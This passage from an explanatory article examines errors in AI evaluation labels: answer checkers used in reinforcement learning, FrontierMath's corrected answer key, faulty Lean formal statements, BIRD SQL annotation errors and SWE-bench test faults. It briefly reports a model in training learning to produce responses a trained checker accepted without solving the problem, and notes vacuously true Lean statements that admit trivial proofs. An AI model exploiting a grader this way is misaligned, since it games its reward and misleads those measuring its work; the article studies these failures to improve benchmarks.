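| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems on which Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer. Without it, the average gains shrink to 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. But a language model graded HardVerify-Math, while Prime Verifier graded the other three tests. Those three scores therefore exclude any correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected, and may understate the benefit of TinyV.

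The repair can help because false rejections can deprive GRPO of training signal. Early in a similar run, Prime Verifier rejected all eight responses to about half of the problems. According to language-model checks, only about 35% of the problems had no correct response. The remaining 15% should have contributed to training but gave GRPO no signal. A single correct response out of eight would have received an advantage of +2.65 if the rule had recognised it. By the end of training, the rule had rejected at least one correct response to about half of the problems.

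Xu and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how quickly accuracy rises, that false rejections make each GRPO update change the model less. The proof is better evidence that false rejections slow learning than that they lower final accuracy, because a smaller change isn't necessarily a worse one.

Developers could instead train only on problems whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR and Prime Verifier. The two models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than training on the harder-to-check problems with the same faulty rule. The datasets differ in other ways, so the form of the answers may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

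Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on larger datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify alone, and then with a small language model that re-examined its rejections:

| Training data | Correct answers rejected by Math-Verify | Final accuracy, rule alone | Final accuracy, rejections re-examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 6% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 12% | 58.7% | 60.6% |
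| WebInstruct-Verified | 53% | 41.4% | 45.0% |

The first two rows show average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the third shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The repair helped each time, but the gain was not proportional to the false rejection rate. Even when Math-Verify rejected about half of the correct science answers, training with it raised accuracy from 36.4% to 41.4%. Training with a rule that rejects many correct answers can still improve a model, as long as the answers it accepts are right. These are the best results from single runs, and the first row uses a different helper model from the other two, so small differences between the gains mean little.

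Some helpers slow training more than others. TinyV added about 6% to the time for each training step, because it only outputs "true" or "false". A version that first wrote out its reasoning performed about as well, but the training run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. The helper that Huang and colleagues used with DeepScaleR also writes out its reasoning, and added 25.7% to the training time.

The choice of checker matters much more when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different checkers and measured its average accuracy on several mathematics and science tests. The model scored 13.3% before training. After training on DeepScaleR, where most answers are simple, it scored 28.7% with Math-Verify as the checker and 30.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model. After training on the researchers' own dataset of complicated answers, it scored 16.3%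 with Math-Verify and 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B. False rejections probably explain part of this gap, but Math-Verify also accepts some wrong answers when they are complicated, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Wrong answers accepted by model judges

Language models accept more correct answers than rules do, but they also tend to accept more wrong ones. On Skywork-OR1 responses, Huang and colleagues found that adding the helper model from their DeepScaleR run reduced false rejections from 12.3% to 9.7%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

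Using a model to check only the answers that the rule rejects saves time, but does little to stop the model from accepting wrong answers. A good rule rejects nearly all wrong answers, so nearly all of them still reach the checking model. A model in training can then learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues trained a checker that did better than its untrained version on a fixed test set. When they used it to supply rewards, the model in training learned to produce responses that the checker accepted although they did not solve the problem. On Skywork-OR1, the final accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rule alone.

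Judges also differ in the errors they make. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), using a different benchmark also called *VerifyBench*, found that models trained specifically as checkers were generally more accurate than general-purpose models, which recognised more correct answers but also accepted more wrong ones. Yan and colleagues likewise found that larger models tended to accept wrong answers.

A judge can also work well in one setting and badly in another. General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, was the helper in the last two rows of the training table, and it improved on the rule both times. It agreed with the human labels on 82.7% of the complicated answers in Principia VerifyBench. Yet when Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on their dataset of such answers, using General-Verifier as the reward, the model's average accuracy fell from 13.3% to 9.5%.

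## Answer keys and formal statements that are wrong

If the recorded answer is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject correct responses and accept ones that repeat the mistake. Errors in the answer key are easy to overlook because a rejected response normally looks like the model's mistake. FrontierMath shows how many of these errors can remain in a benchmark that experts wrote and reviewed.

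### The FrontierMath answer key

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. The answer also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone would have less than a 1% chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, but second reviews of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in 20.

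Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7%, which includes fatal ambiguities in the question as well as faults in the answer key or the checking script. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

The true share was at least four times higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the outcome, published on 12 June:

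| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (research level) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Many of the errors were apparently small slips. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary by abvx, mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one results, and correct ideas implemented incorrectly in the checking code.

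Some of these errors are in the grading program or the question rather than the label. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. One fixed a faulty grading program, and five models gained credit when Epoch re-graded their old answers. The other fixed a misstated question. When a question is misstated, the recorded answer can be right for the question the author intended but wrong for the one the model receives.

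The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of what the reviewers missed. An expert may need days to solve one from scratch, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution instead can easily miss the author's mistake. Guessproof answers make errors harder to notice, because a wrong twelve-digit number looks as plausible as the right one. Second reviewers face the same obstacles, so their estimate of one in 20 may include only the errors that another careful reading can catch.

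### Higher scores in the same order

Scores rose sharply with version 2 of FrontierMath. Tech Jacks Solutions lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4 under the old version, while Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives 87.7% and 78.0% for version 2.

The corrections can account for the whole rise on Tiers 1–3. Only 172 of the original 300 problems had no known error. If every error caused the checker to reject the right answer, a perfect model would have scored 57%, and a model that could solve 87.7% of sound problems would have scored

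$$0.877 \times \tfrac{172}{300} \approx 50\%$$

which is close to the 52% that GPT-5.5 Pro achieved. The Tier 4 scores fit less well. Leaving out the two public problems, they correspond to 19 correct answers out of 48 before and 32 out of 41 afterwards. That is 13 more correct answers, but Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Some of the gain must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs or different settings.

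The ranking of the models changed little, according to Digital Applied's summary of an Epoch newsletter. This would be expected if most of the errors made a problem impossible for every model. Two models that solve 90% and 80% of sound problems would score about 52% and 46% on the faulty version of Tiers 1–3, so the gap between them would shrink but their order would stay the same. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that an answer key is right.

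The errors did more damage to conclusions about what models could not do. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled its runs of all models and found that 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. After estimating how many more would be solved with repeated attempts, and allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20% of the problems. But 57% is also the share of Tiers 1–3 problems that had no known error. The solved problems and the problems without known errors need not be the same, but on many of the unsolved problems the right answer probably earned no credit.

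Epoch had also picked ten unsolved problems at random and given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All of the attempts failed, which could mean that the problems were too hard for GPT-5 or that the answer keys were wrong.

### Rejected answers that agree

Rejected answers can help distinguish a hard problem from a wrong key. A model that can't solve a problem will often give different wrong answers on different attempts, but if the key is wrong, capable models should keep giving the same rejected answer. Agreement is especially informative on FrontierMath, where two models are unlikely to guess the same large number.

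Several models answered 281718171540 to one of the public problems, and the checker marked that answer wrong. Epoch AI later found an error in the problem statement and confirmed that the answer was right for the question as written.

Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Epoch divided its October 2025 runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two groups. It inferred that models from different developers have similar skills. If so, they may also share weaknesses.

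How much to conclude from their agreement also depends on how common errors in the key are. Suppose that models settle on the same rejected answer for half of the problems with a wrong key, and for 5% of those with a right key. If 7% of the keys are wrong, the probability that a disputed key is wrong is

$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.5}{0.07 \times 0.5 + 0.93 \times 0.05} \approx 43\%$$

If 42% are wrong, the same calculation gives 88%. So even under Epoch's original estimate, repeated disagreement with the key was a good reason to re-examine a problem, but not enough to overturn the key without checking the mathematics. Disagreement from 2024 models was much weaker evidence of an error, since none of the six that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

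According to abvx, GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors. An audit that relies on models to flag errors can miss a wrong answer key if the models make the same mistake as the key's author. The models' wrong answers then match the key and raise their scores, so the errors that remain in version 2 may inflate scores more than the ones Epoch removed.

### What a proof checker certifies

Asking for a formal proof removes the need for an answer key. The model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses this method for 68 conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved when the benchmark was made, so there were no answers to record.

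A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the statement supplied, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the kernel in a clean environment. If the submission passes these checks, the formal statement is almost certainly true.

The formal statement now serves as the reference label, and it can be wrong. Someone has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what the author meant. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, reviewed those translations. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* still warns that errors may exist.

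Leaving out a single word can make a hard theorem trivial. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems in Lean. The original exercise concerns a sequence that satisfies the following condition for every positive whole number *n*, where the sum runs over the divisors *d* of *n*:

$$\sum_{d \mid n} a_d = 2^n$$

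The task is to prove that *n* divides $a_n$ for every *n*. The condition determines the sequence. It gives $a_1 = 2$ for *n* = 1 and $a_1 + a_2 = 4$ for *n* = 2, so $a_2 = 2$. The next two terms are 6 and 12, and each of these four terms is divisible by its position. Proving this for every *n* takes some number theory.

The Lean version omits "positive", so the condition must also hold for *n* = 0. Lean's mathematical library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but the right-hand side is $2^0 = 1$. The condition therefore requires 0 = 1, and no sequence can satisfy it.

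A statement about all sequences that meet an impossible condition is *vacuously true*, whatever its conclusion. A model can prove the Lean theorem by setting *n* to 0 and pointing out the contradiction. The same argument would prove that *n* never divides $a_n$. The kernel correctly accepts either proof, but neither solves the exercise.

Number types cause a different problem. Subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 4 = 0. Another FormalMath problem compares the set *M* of all numbers *a*² + 1 with the set *N* of all numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The formal version calculates the second expression in natural numbers:

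| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value of *b*² − 4*b* + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Value in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

*M* contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, *N* contains all of these and also 1, so *M* is a proper subset of *N*, as the problem claims. In the Lean version, *N* contains neither 1 nor 2 and is instead a proper subset of *M*. The formal statement is therefore false, and even a model that solves the original problem correctly can't prove it.

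### The audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They found several types:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A problem about 997 points in a plane doesn't require the points to be different, so all of them could coincide | The statement is false |
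| Missing part of the task | An Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the formal version has only the inequality | The task is easier |
| Contradictory condition | A condition on the shortest period of a repeating word also rules out a period of zero, which every word has | The statement is vacuously true |
| Error in the original problem | The textbook solution of an equation has two variables swapped | The statement is false |
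| Unsound axiom | The file declares a claim as an axiom, so a model can cite it instead of proving it | The task is trivial |

Their automatic checkers looked for risky patterns, such as a division with no guarantee of a nonzero divisor, and reported any they could not prove harmless. Other checkers searched for counterexamples and for conditions that nothing could satisfy. Together the checkers produced 4,833 findings, and Lean could certify the fault in 398 of them.

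Neither number is an error rate. Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, some are false alarms, and one problem can trigger several findings. The total also covers 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so a fault that appears in several versions is counted each time. Half of the 398 certified faults appear to be axioms in ProverBench. In the full version of FormalMath, the checkers certified 141 faults among 5,560 problems.

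The certified faults also leave out many errors of meaning. A formal statement can drop half of the original question and still be sound, and only a comparison with the original will reveal the omission. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on this task, using 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a project that translates research theorems, instructs its AI auditor to look for subtle errors and suggests testing definitions and theorems on special cases. Setting *n* to 0 in the FormalMath exercise is one such test.

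Human auditors can also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the formal version of a ProofNet linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The condition is missing, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so the formal version is correct and more general than the textbook's.

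Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with certified faults that had made them unprovable. Of two proof-writing models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing ProofNet statements that had been too weak lowered the models' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can produce a plausible score because the errors partly cancel.

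Weak formal statements can also mislead people about research results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle resolved Erdős problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed that the problem had been mistranslated until the system found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly easy proof is a warning sign that the formal statement may be wrong, just as repeated agreement on a rejected answer is a warning sign that a FrontierMath answer key may be wrong.

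Some false acceptances come from the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a bug in the search command `apply?` could make the program report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The formal statements in these cases may have been correct, since the fault was in the checking software.

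### Recorded database queries

In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a model receives a question in English and writes a query in SQL, the language used to query most databases. The evaluation program runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. Two queries written very differently can return the same results, so this method avoids many of the formatting problems that affect mathematics checkers, but it depends entirely on the reference query being right.

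Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD, one of the most popular text-to-SQL benchmarks, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. One question asks for the state special schools with the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The recorded query ranks the schools by the "Enrollment (K-12)" column, which also includes kindergarten.

Suppose one school has 300 pupils, 60 of them in kindergarten, and another has 280, with 10 in kindergarten. The recorded query returns the first school, but the second has more pupils in grades 1 to 12 (270 against 240). A model whose query excludes kindergarten would be marked wrong. If the same school leads on both counts, the two queries give the same result, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

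The benchmark also supplies a hint with this question that grades 1 to 12 means K-12. A model that follows the hint will reproduce the error and be marked correct.

Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the 498 distinct examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the BIRD benchmark's development set. An earlier audit had found errors in 32.3%. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark, they found errors in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public queries. One of its recorded queries swaps latitude and longitude, so it retrieves data for northern Ukraine in response to a question about the weather near a point in the Persian Gulf.

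These percentages include examples with ambiguous questions or wrong hints as well as those with wrong queries. To find the errors, an AI agent ran test queries on the databases and wrote a report on each example. Two people independently checked every example the agent flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. On Mini-Dev, 83% of the agent's flags were correct. The agent missed about 14% of the errors from the earlier audit. People also searched for further cases of recurring mistakes, but some errors probably remain.

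BIRD's makers used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but as with FrontierMath, that process left far more errors than one would expect. In BIRD, the difficulty was often knowing the subject or the database, such as what "K-12" covers, rather than doing long calculations.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from BIRD's full development set and corrected all the errors they found. They then tested 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

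The ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected sample was only 0.32. With 100 questions, systems with similar scores can swap ranks by chance, but chance can't easily explain a jump of 19 points on the same questions.

FrontierMath's ranking held after its answers were corrected, and one likely reason is that the wrong answers were almost impossible to match. In BIRD, a system can often match a wrong answer easily, by following a misleading hint or making the same natural misreading as the annotator. Such a system gets credit that a system interpreting the question correctly is denied.

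## Unit tests taken from one reference fix

BIRD's comparison of query results fails when the recorded query is wrong. In SWE-bench, the recorded fix usually solves the problem, but the tests that came with it can reject other fixes that work just as well and accept fixes that don't work.

### From a bug report to a set of tests

The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. Each task is based on a problem report, called an *issue*. The developer who resolved the issue submitted the reference fix and *unit tests* together in a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code. A unit test is a short program that runs one part of the code and compares the result with an expected value.

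OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark uses two groups of tests. The *evaluation tests* fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. The *regression tests* pass before and after the fix, and check that a change hasn't broken anything else. A model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It solves the task only if its code change, or *patch*, passes every test in both groups.

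The tests are meant to check that a patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else, but each one is only guaranteed to distinguish the old code from the reference fix. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this allows two kinds of error. A wrong patch can pass if a test tries only one example of the required behaviour, and a correct patch can fail if a test depends on a message or function name that only the reference fix uses. The paper cites a study of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program.

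Passing the before-and-after check guarantees little about how tests will perform on other patches. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran those tests on an average of 133 other patches per issue. The best agent's tests distinguished the old code from the reference fix on 59.3% of the issues, but they also agreed with the official tests about every patch on only 9.2% of the issues.

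That is a strict standard, and some of the disagreements may come from errors in the official tests. One issue is a request for the web server Caddy to accept several default addresses. The official tests require the addresses in a particular order, but the agent's test doesn't, and the issue doesn't mention order.

### A missing function name and two missing issues

The tests for pylint-4551 import a function, `get_annotation`, that does not appear in the issue. The issue concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. A user gives an example with an argument written as `a: str = None` and would like the diagram to show that `a` is a string. A model can add this in many ways, but without a function named `get_annotation`, its patch fails before any test in the file checks a diagram. Running pyreverse on the user's example would be a better check of whether the patch works.

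The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` takes numbers *a*, *n* and *p*, and finds values of *x* for which $x^n$ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses a solution of

$$x^5 \equiv 17^2 \pmod{17}$$

Since 17² is divisible by 17, *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. A model can fix this by adding a check for the case where *p* divides *a*.

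The developer's pull request also resolved two other issues with the same function, and its summary mentions support for non-prime values of *p*, which can require much more work. For example, $x^2 \equiv 1 \pmod{15}$ has four solutions (1, 4, 11 and 14). The tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only the one about *x* = 0. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

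The pylint test requires a name that makes no difference to pyreverse users. The extra SymPy tests check useful behaviour, and they would be fair if the description included the other two issues. Whether the SymPy tests or the description is at fault depends on which the benchmark's makers would rather change.

*PAIChecker* (2026) reports that the pull request doesn't match the issue in 68 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. Twelve of these follow the SymPy pattern. In others the label itself is defective. Fourteen reference fixes introduced bugs that developers had to fix later, and 16 solved only part of the problem.

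### Screening and re-auditing SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. The company had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each one, and excluded any task that received even one severe rating. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid patches and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and the screening excluded 68.3% in total.

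In scikit-learn-14520, an example from the original benchmark, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The test requires the function to warn that the argument is deprecated, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model that reads only the issue has almost no chance of producing that wording.

The screening was deliberately strict, but many faults survived it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The percentages imply these counts:

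| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the implementation, as in pylint-4551 | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description omits, as in sympy-18199 | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In its summary of the audit, OpenAI attributes all of these faults to tests that reject functionally correct work. In the body, it attributes them more accurately to "test design and/or problem description". Its next audit supports the broader wording. There, OpenAI classed the fault in the second row as an "underspecified prompt", which is a problem with the description, instead of "wide tests".

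The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, so the overall rate is at least that high, but the audit can't show how much higher. Applying the audited group's 59.4% rate to all 500 tasks would give 297 faulty ones, which is probably far too many, because a faulty test makes models fail and so makes a task more likely to be audited. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be faulty too. If o3 consistently solves a task, the tests accept the patches o3 tends to write, but they may still reject other correct ones. An audit of failures will also miss most tests that are too weak, since those help models pass.

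If no model could pass the faulty tasks, which make up at least 16.4% of the total, no score could exceed 83.6%. The best published score was close to that limit, having risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months.

### The audit and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Each task description lists requirements and names any new functions that the tests use, which should prevent faults like the one in pylint-4551.

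In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30%. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

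The two reviews differed most on tests that are too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, although the agents judged only 72.6% of the tasks sound and the engineers only 65.9%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents considered broken. The tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task left out.

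In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released a repaired version of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). In 223 of those, the only specific change was to the grading files, so 66% can't be read as the share of tasks that gave wrong verdicts. They attribute 141 of the 480 to requirements that appear in the tests but not in the description, and 34 to insufficient tests.

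Dan and colleagues usually repaired the description and left the tests unchanged. In one task, the model has to extend vuls, a security scanner, to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the test requires `Sample`, but a program that followed the original description would report `Sample.app`. No system they had tested solved this task. After they added to the description that the program should remove `.app`, all five systems solved it.

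To check such repairs, they asked an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix to write a solution from the new description. They kept a repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. If a test depended on how the developer had written the reference fix, they removed the task, because describing that detail would have given away the solution. The best system they tested solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks.

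### Would every correct fix pass?

Reviews by engineers are expensive. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tested whether language models can find *overspecified* tests, which require something that the description leaves open. They ask the models to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The models then judge whether correct fixes written by these developers would all pass the evaluation tests.

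Two models from different companies judge each task from its description and tests, without seeing the project's code or the reference fix. They score it from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable correct fix would pass. A score of 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as one exact wording of a message. A score of 4 means the tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a new function that the description never names. A task counts as overspecified only if both models give it at least 3.

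One flagged task, django-16667, is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the text "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify what to return. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on 206 tasks that they had not used to develop it. They took the answers from earlier human reviews and published results:

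| Tasks | Evidence | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 67 overspecified tasks excluded from SWE-bench Verified | All three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid fixes | 65 |
| 45 overspecified tasks from SWE-Bench Pro | Another research team had repaired their tests for being too narrow | 35 |
| 94 sound tasks from SWE-bench Verified | All three reviewers approved the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 systems passed, with varied code | 4 |

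The models caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. All of these tasks were clear cases, so the error rates on borderline tasks are probably higher. The false-flag rate on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown because the researchers had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound.

On the full benchmarks, the two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was still more than 50 percentage points when Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks that developers had rated as equally difficult.

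### Regrading rejected patches

Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and graded the patches again, because a low pass rate doesn't prove that the rejected patches were correct. They collected 2,186 failed patches that the top 30 systems had written for flagged tasks, and used only those that had passed all the regression tests. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the two judges, then edited the evaluation tests to remove requirements that the description doesn't support.

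They accepted a new version of the tests if the old code still failed it and if the reference fix and the patches that had passed the original tests also passed the new version. Claude produced an acceptable version for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined to change the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) then passed.

Loosening any test will let more patches pass, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu used 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told Claude that the tests for these tasks were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. In another version, Claude could decline and had no comments from the judges.

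| | Flagged tasks | Unflagged tasks, loosening required | Unflagged tasks, loosening optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 | 417 |
| Tasks with acceptable new tests | 93 of 108 | 76 of 79 | 0 of 79 |
| Patches that then passed | 61% | 29% | 0% |

The forced control shows that a patch can pass loosened tests without being correct. Of the 120 patches that passed, 96 came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu examined some patches from each of these tasks. In four of the five, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one that the original test had rightly covered.

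The 0% in the last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because Claude had already judged these tests to be fair and was partly repeating that judgment when it declined to change them. With the same instructions and no comments from the judges, it loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of the patches passed.

The task pylint-4661 shows how a loosened test can correct one error and introduce another. The issue is a request for pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that, according to the issue, puts data in `~/.local/share`. The reference fix uses the cache directory instead. The original test requires that location, and none of the top 30 systems passed it.

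The new test accepts any full path that names pylint, as long as it isn't the old location or directly inside the user's home directory. All 30 patches passed, including one that used the location named in the issue. But the test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary location that the issue gives no reason to use. The conditions for accepting a new test can't prevent this, because they require it to reject only one wrong program, the old code.

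If every newly accepted patch were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds. The forced control adds only two to six tasks per system.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

The original tests also miss many wrong patches. The issue in django-16527 concerns a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Since copying creates a new record, the button should appear for users with permission to add records. One model's patch shows it only to users who can both add and change records. The patch passed because the original tests included no user who could add records but not change them.

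*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The method first finds code related to the reference fix that the existing tests never run, and adds tests that run it. A model then writes incorrect patches that pass the tests, and further tests to reject those patches. Of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The leading system dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

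Stronger tests can repeat the fault of the original ones, because the models that write them are given the reference fix. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53, the new tests enforced details of the reference fix. In pytest-7205, for example, the testing tool pytest crashes when it displays certain binary values. The reference fix also shortens the displayed values to 42 characters, although the issue doesn't require this and the function's normal limit is 240. The new test rejected anything longer than 42 characters, so it would have rejected correct patches.

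They corrected the tests for these 53 tasks by hand, and the 19.8% includes the corrected versions. Without these tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The 53 tasks are 10.6% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, even after the corrections. Some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

A stricter test may also be unfair. In django-10973, Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong because they fail when the password is a number. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a developer might reasonably have left out the conversion.

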